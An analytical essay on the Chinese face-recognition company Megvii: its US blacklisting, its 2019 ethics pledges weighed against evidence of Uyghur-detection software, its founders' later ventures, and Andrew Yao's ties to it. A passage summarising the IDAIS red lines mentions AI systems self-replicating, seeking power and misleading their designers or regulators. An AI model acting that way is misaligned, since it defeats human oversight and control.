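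The removal also does not clear Megvii of the accusations about Xinjiang, which were never the basis for this list. A company belongs on the list only if it operates in the United States, directly or indirectly, and has certain ties to the Chinese military or defence industry. The Pentagon could have removed Megvii just because the company had no American operations, which was its reason for removing ten other companies in 2026.

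### How much harm did the listing do?

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy, so foreign revenue is the wrong measure of its effect. A company could sell only in China and still depend on Nvidia for the chips to train its networks. TechNode nevertheless predicted in October 2019 that the effect on Megvii would be limited because less than 5% of its revenue came from abroad. Ma and Wang quote one analyst who said the listed AI companies used "tons of chips" from American suppliers and another who thought they could switch to Chinese ones.

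Lai and Lv report that foreign revenue made up only 0.3% of Megvii's total in 2016. That revenue was growing every year, so the damage to Megvii's reputation may have driven away more future customers than existing ones.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the Entity List on Megvii or similar Chinese AI companies, so the best substitute is a rough comparison with its rivals. SenseTime was added on the same day as Megvii and still went public in Hong Kong in December 2021. Yitu, also added that day, gave up its application to go public in Shanghai in 2021. Being on the list was therefore a handicap, but at least one company overcame it. Megvii had the further disadvantage of being in the middle of a share offering when it was added.

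The effects of the listing also become harder to isolate over time. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of the most advanced chips to all Chinese companies, so from then on Megvii would have had trouble buying them anyway. The South China Morning Post reported new layoffs at Megvii that month and mentioned the worsening technology dispute between the two countries as background. American restrictions probably contributed to the layoffs, but Megvii had also been losing money for years and was still waiting to raise money from a share sale that never happened.

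### Megvii and its founders in late 2026

Megvii still appears to be on the Entity List. BIS would have to publish a rule to remove it, and there is no sign of one. Megvii was also on the Treasury's list as of June 2026, according to AI Analytics. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published the same month, lists SenseTime, Yitu, Hikvision, Dahua and Alibaba, but not Megvii.

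A Megvii subsidiary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not named on the Entity List does not currently need a licence merely because Megvii owns it. The list traditionally applied only to the legal entities it named. In September 2025 BIS extended it to any company in which listed entities own at least 50%, directly or indirectly, but that November it suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

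Megvii has also become a smaller company. Its warehouse robotics business split off in July 2024 as Atomix, with annual revenue of nearly a billion yuan, according to the TMTPost column. Its driving software unit went to Qianli Technology in August 2025, as Cao (2026) reports in *“卖不动”车的千里科技，还能否撑起印奇“AI+车”的双线叙事*. Megvii presumably still has its older face recognition and city businesses, but it is private and has published no recent accounts showing what it now sells. The column's title is an exaggeration, since Tech Buzz China still listed Yin Qi as Megvii's chairman in June 2026. The column also treats the founders' January 2025 pledge of all their Megvii shares to a Chongqing state investment fund as a farewell, but pledging shares as security is not selling them.

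Yin now works mainly outside Megvii. He chairs both StepFun, which develops language models, and Qianli, a car and motorcycle maker that has moved into driving software, according to a China Securities Journal report of 27 November 2026. Qianli's largest customer is the carmaker Geely, which is also a major shareholder, and Qianli's driving system was in more than 530,000 cars by August 2026, according to Cao.

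Tang Wenbin founded Dexmal, a robotics company, in March 2025. Dexmal's investors include Alibaba, SenseTime and StepFun, and it bought Atomix in June 2026. Yang Mu's path is less clear. According to the TMTPost column, he joined Yin in Qianli's driving business, worked on warehouse automation and withdrew from public view.

Megvii's listing does not apply to the founders' new companies. If the suspended ownership rule takes effect in January, it will cover only those at least half owned by Megvii or other listed entities.

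## What did Megvii promise about ethics, and what does the case say about the Yao Class?

Megvii made its public commitments on ethics in the summer of 2019, a few months before the US government put it on the Entity List. On 8 July, Megvii (2019) published six principles for its work on AI, which it said were based on its own management standards. In the Hong Kong prospectus it filed on 25 August, it added a human rights pledge for customers, a whistle-blowing procedure and an ethics committee.

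Megvii needed to repair its reputation. The New York Times had named it in April among the makers of Uyghur recognition software, and by August the US government was reportedly considering a blacklist, according to Quartz. Quartz interpreted the chief executive's letter in the prospectus as a response to such concerns. But a company can adopt good rules for selfish reasons, so it is more useful to ask what the rules required and who could enforce them than why Megvii adopted them.

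### The six principles

The principles cover integrity, human oversight, technical robustness, fairness, accountability and privacy. Under integrity, Megvii promised to obey the law and follow "generally-accepted ethical principles". It also said "we do not weaponize our technologies", but did not define weaponizing. If the word covers only the building of weapons, none of the evidence about Uyghurs conflicts with the promise. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, uses the word more broadly when it says that the Chinese government "weaponizes AI against specific ethnic groups". A Uyghur alarm counts as a weapon under that broader meaning. The promise to obey the law did not prevent Megvii from building one, since Chinese police standards recommended ethnicity detection.

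A Uyghur alarm could even satisfy several of the other principles. An officer still decides what happens next, which is a form of human oversight, and greater accuracy would make the alarm more robust. Under fairness, Megvii said that developers should minimise systematic biases and that AI should be available to everyone regardless of race. That principle covers errors in the software and who gets to use it, but not whom its users target. Under privacy, Megvii promised to protect the personal information of "end users", but the end user of a police camera system is arguably the police force, not the person walking past.

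Accountability is the easiest principle to test. Megvii said companies should promptly acknowledge and address any bias or "other negative impact" once someone had identified it. But Megvii seems never to have explained how its software passed Huawei's test of a "Uyghur alert", which is hard to reconcile with the principle.

Huawei tested the alarm software 18 months before Megvii published its principles, though, so it would be unfair to say that Megvii broke them by building it. Megvii also filed its patent application mentioning Uyghur tags a month before publishing the principles. No dated evidence of ethnic labelling at Megvii comes from after July 2019. The principles may have changed something, or outsiders may not have found later documents. But if Megvii already had the management standards on which it based the principles, those standards had not prevented the alarm.

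Megvii set no penalty for breaking the principles and named nobody outside the company who could enforce them. It offered the principles as a "valuable reference for the AI industry".

### The customers' pledge

According to Quartz, Megvii wrote in the prospectus that it required customers to promise not to use its technology for "illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringement of human rights". The terms of use for Face++ contained the same promise. Only Megvii could enforce the promise, and only against the customer who made it.

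This could work reasonably well for Face++. The platform runs online, so Megvii can see which accounts are using it and cut them off. It has already checked the use of one account, the one in the Xinjiang police app.

The promise would be much harder to enforce for city systems. Most of those customers were system integrators, so the promise did not come from the police who would operate the cameras. Megvii could have required integrators to get the same promise from the police, but it is unclear whether it did. Anyone the police stopped because of the software had no contract with Megvii and would have had to rely on the company to enforce the promise.

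Megvii would also have had to accuse some of its most important users. Police in more than 260 cities used its technology, which had led to some 10,000 arrests, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Quartz. The Chinese government denies abusing human rights in Xinjiang, so Megvii would have contradicted the government if it had cut off a police force over the treatment of Uyghurs. Megvii does not seem to have announced any enforcement of the pledge.

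### The ethics committee

Employees could "raise concerns confidentially" with the ethics committee about irresponsible acts, according to Dai's *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*. The committee would then brief the board on its decisions and recommendations. MERICS noted that Megvii was one of the few Chinese AI companies to create such an internal body.

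The committee's power was mostly advisory. If it had objected to a police contract, it would have needed the board to act, and the founders held most of the company's voting rights. The whistle-blowing procedure was for employees, so it gave the people under surveillance no way to complain.

External members could have made the committee more independent, since they could resign and say why. In its prospectus, Megvii listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member. But Lagarrigue told IPVM in 2020, "I was never part of it". He said Megvii had approached him in mid-2019 and that he had declined later that year, before the committee was assembled.

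If Lagarrigue is right, Megvii misinformed investors. Either he had already declined by 25 August and Megvii listed him anyway, or he was still considering the offer and the committee that Megvii said it had set up did not yet exist. The less damning explanation is that Megvii expected him to accept and wrote the prospectus too early. His account does not cover the other members or what they did. In 2021 MERICS still found it unclear what the committee had changed, if anything.

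Megvii's Hong Kong share offering failed, which left the company without the outsiders best placed to enforce its ethics commitments. Investors who bought shares would have had a reason, and probably some legal means, to hold Megvii to what it had told them.

### Yin Qi's view, and the case for voluntary rules

Yin Qi, then chief executive, wrote in the letter to investors that Megvii, as a pioneer, had to "make sure our technology is engineering good in the world". He insisted that "these are real policies, not mere words", but conceded that it was early days. He also described the ethical problems of AI as "not unique to China or to Megvii". That is true of privacy and bias in general, but less true of Xinjiang, where the police were using surveillance to help detain people on a huge scale.

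Feng and Dai report in *Megvii CEO says US ban will hit its supply of servers* that, after the listing, Yin wrote to his staff that the company could no longer directly buy American servers and graphics processors. He blamed Chinese companies for neglecting core technology and fundamental research, and did not attack the United States. The reported passages contain nothing about Uyghurs or about whether the American accusation was true.

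There is still a good case that Megvii's rules were worth having. In 2019 China had few specific limits on face recognition, and a government think tank soon described companies as the main bodies for governing AI in the near term. A Megvii executive sat on the science ministry's AI governance committee, so the company's experience could inform national policy. Published commitments also give outsiders something to check. IPVM could ask Lagarrigue about Megvii's ethics committee only because the company had published his name.

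The rules were probably most useful for restraining commercial customers, such as an app developer misusing Face++. Chinese privacy law has since become stricter for companies, but according to MERICS it leaves the government almost free to collect data for policing. Voluntary rules could in theory fill that gap, because a company can refuse business that the law allows. But MERICS argues that Chinese companies have limited ability to resist the state, and political and financial reasons not to try. Megvii's rules were therefore weakest in its policing business, where the law also offered the least protection.

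### Andrew Yao's ties to Megvii

Yao taught all three founders at Tsinghua, and in November 2017 he became principal adviser to Megvii's new academic committee, according to Biometric Update's *Face++ appoints Andrew Yao as academic committee principal advisor*. This committee was separate from the later ethics committee. Yin said Megvii had run into basic questions that needed "better theoretical frameworks" and wanted a better way to combine theory with practice.

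Huawei tested the Uyghur alert about two months after the appointment. Nothing connects the two events, and a committee on theory would not normally review the functions of a police product. It is unclear how much Yao did for the committee or when his role ended.

Yao remained on good terms with the company after the listing. On 25 March, five and a half months after the US listed it, Megvii launched MegEngine, its software for training neural networks, as open source. In a press release about the launch, Megvii (2020) wrote that it had received "congratulatory messages and comments" from Yao and from Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive. Because the launch was about training software and the release does not quote Yao's message, this is evidence that he was still willing to support the company's research in public, but not that he approved of its police work or rejected the American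 accusation.

Yao does not appear to have spoken publicly about Xinjiang or the listing. He rarely talks to foreign media and did not respond to Bloomberg's interview requests for a 2022 profile that the South China Morning Post carried. A Chinese academic might say nothing about Xinjiang because he agrees with the government, disagrees but is being careful, or has not looked into it, so Yao's silence is not evidence of what he thinks.

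### What Yao's AI safety work covers

Yao has spoken much more openly about the dangers of advanced AI. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he said that AI was like a new species far more powerful than humans and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call him one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. They also say he helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes.

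In 2023 he helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. His co-founders were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines that participants agreed on at the Beijing meeting in March 2024. Under them, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly seek power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do these things. The participants described the list as "non-exhaustive", but a camera system that labels faces as Uyghur would not cross any of the five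 lines.

The London Declaration, which Yao signed in 2026, is mainly about cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The signatories warned that non-state groups with little technical skill would soon have some of the attack capabilities of states. In Xinjiang the problem is almost the reverse, because the state is using technology against its own residents.

State surveillance does come up in a paper Yao co-wrote, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper lists "pervasive surveillance" among the things AI could make easier, especially in the hands of a few powerful actors, but doesn't mention surveillance again. It also says that society must deal with existing harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, as well as future ones. Most of its argument is about misuse and loss of control.

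Its proposals would also do little about a case like Megvii's. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the few most powerful AI systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and Megvii's face recognition in 2018 was far less powerful. The proposals would also give governments more power to inspect AI companies and halt dangerous projects, but that would not help when the government is the customer.

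This gap is not peculiar to Yao, since Bengio and Hinton worked on the same paper and were freer to criticise China. It also makes sense for scientists from rival countries to concentrate on dangers that threaten both countries. A joint statement condemning surveillance in Xinjiang would probably have ended Chinese participation. Singer and colleagues note that research priorities at Chinese universities stay in line with national objectives, which allows work on runaway AI but probably not criticism of the Xinjiang police.

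### Does the case count against the Yao Class?

Human Rights Watch and IPVM have criticised Megvii, and MERICS has criticised Chinese AI companies more generally, but no published critic seems to have blamed the Yao Class. Any case against the programme therefore has to be inferred from the facts. Megvii built software to pick out Uyghurs. The Yao Class trained the company's founders and brought them together, and its head later advised them. Tsinghua takes credit for Megvii's success, so it should accept some of the blame for what the company did.

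The Huawei test supports the charge about the software, but the case for blaming the Yao Class is weaker. A university does not direct its graduates' companies, and the class taught general computer science. Yin also worked on face recognition as an intern at Microsoft, and few people would blame Microsoft for Megvii because of that.

Most other graduates took different paths, usually into further study. The South China Morning Post's examples of graduates who went into business include Lou Tiancheng of the self-driving company Pony.ai, Hu Yuanming, who runs a computer graphics company, and Zou Hao, whose company uses AI for medical diagnosis. These examples come from a profile of successful alumni, so they are not a representative sample, but there is no sign that the programme steered its students towards surveillance.

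Demand from the police explains why Megvii got into this business better than the Yao Class does, since that demand affected all the companies that sold to them. The US government listed seven other Chinese companies for the same reason as Megvii, and three of them, Hikvision, Dahua and iFlytek, are older than the class. This suggests that a different education for Megvii's founders would not have kept such software off the market. Megvii is still responsible for what it built, even if a rival would have built it instead.

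A narrower complaint is that the class should have taught its students more about ethics. The current curriculum requires them to understand professional responsibility, but it is unclear what the founders, who entered in 2006 and 2007, were taught about it. In March 2026 Yao and colleagues discussed AI safety with a visiting delegation at Tsinghua's College of AI, where he is also dean. The meeting shows an interest in the subject, but not that undergraduates are taught it.

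Yao's relationship with Megvii is more serious than the teaching, because he chose to advise the company after its founders had graduated. When he sent his congratulations in March 2020, the American accusation was public, but the Huawei test was not. Blaming him for the Uyghur alarm would require evidence that he knew about it or had some say over Megvii's products, and there is none. One can fairly say only that he continued to let his name be associated with a company facing a grave accusation.

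The argument about credit is stronger. Tsinghua's 2021 admissions guide still presented Megvii as one of the programme's successes, more than a year after the listing. A university can admire its graduates' technical work without endorsing everything they sell, but if it advertises a company as proof of good teaching, it can't reasonably treat that company's conduct as irrelevant. This criticism applies to how Tsinghua promotes the Yao Class, not to the hundreds of graduates who had nothing to do with Megvii.
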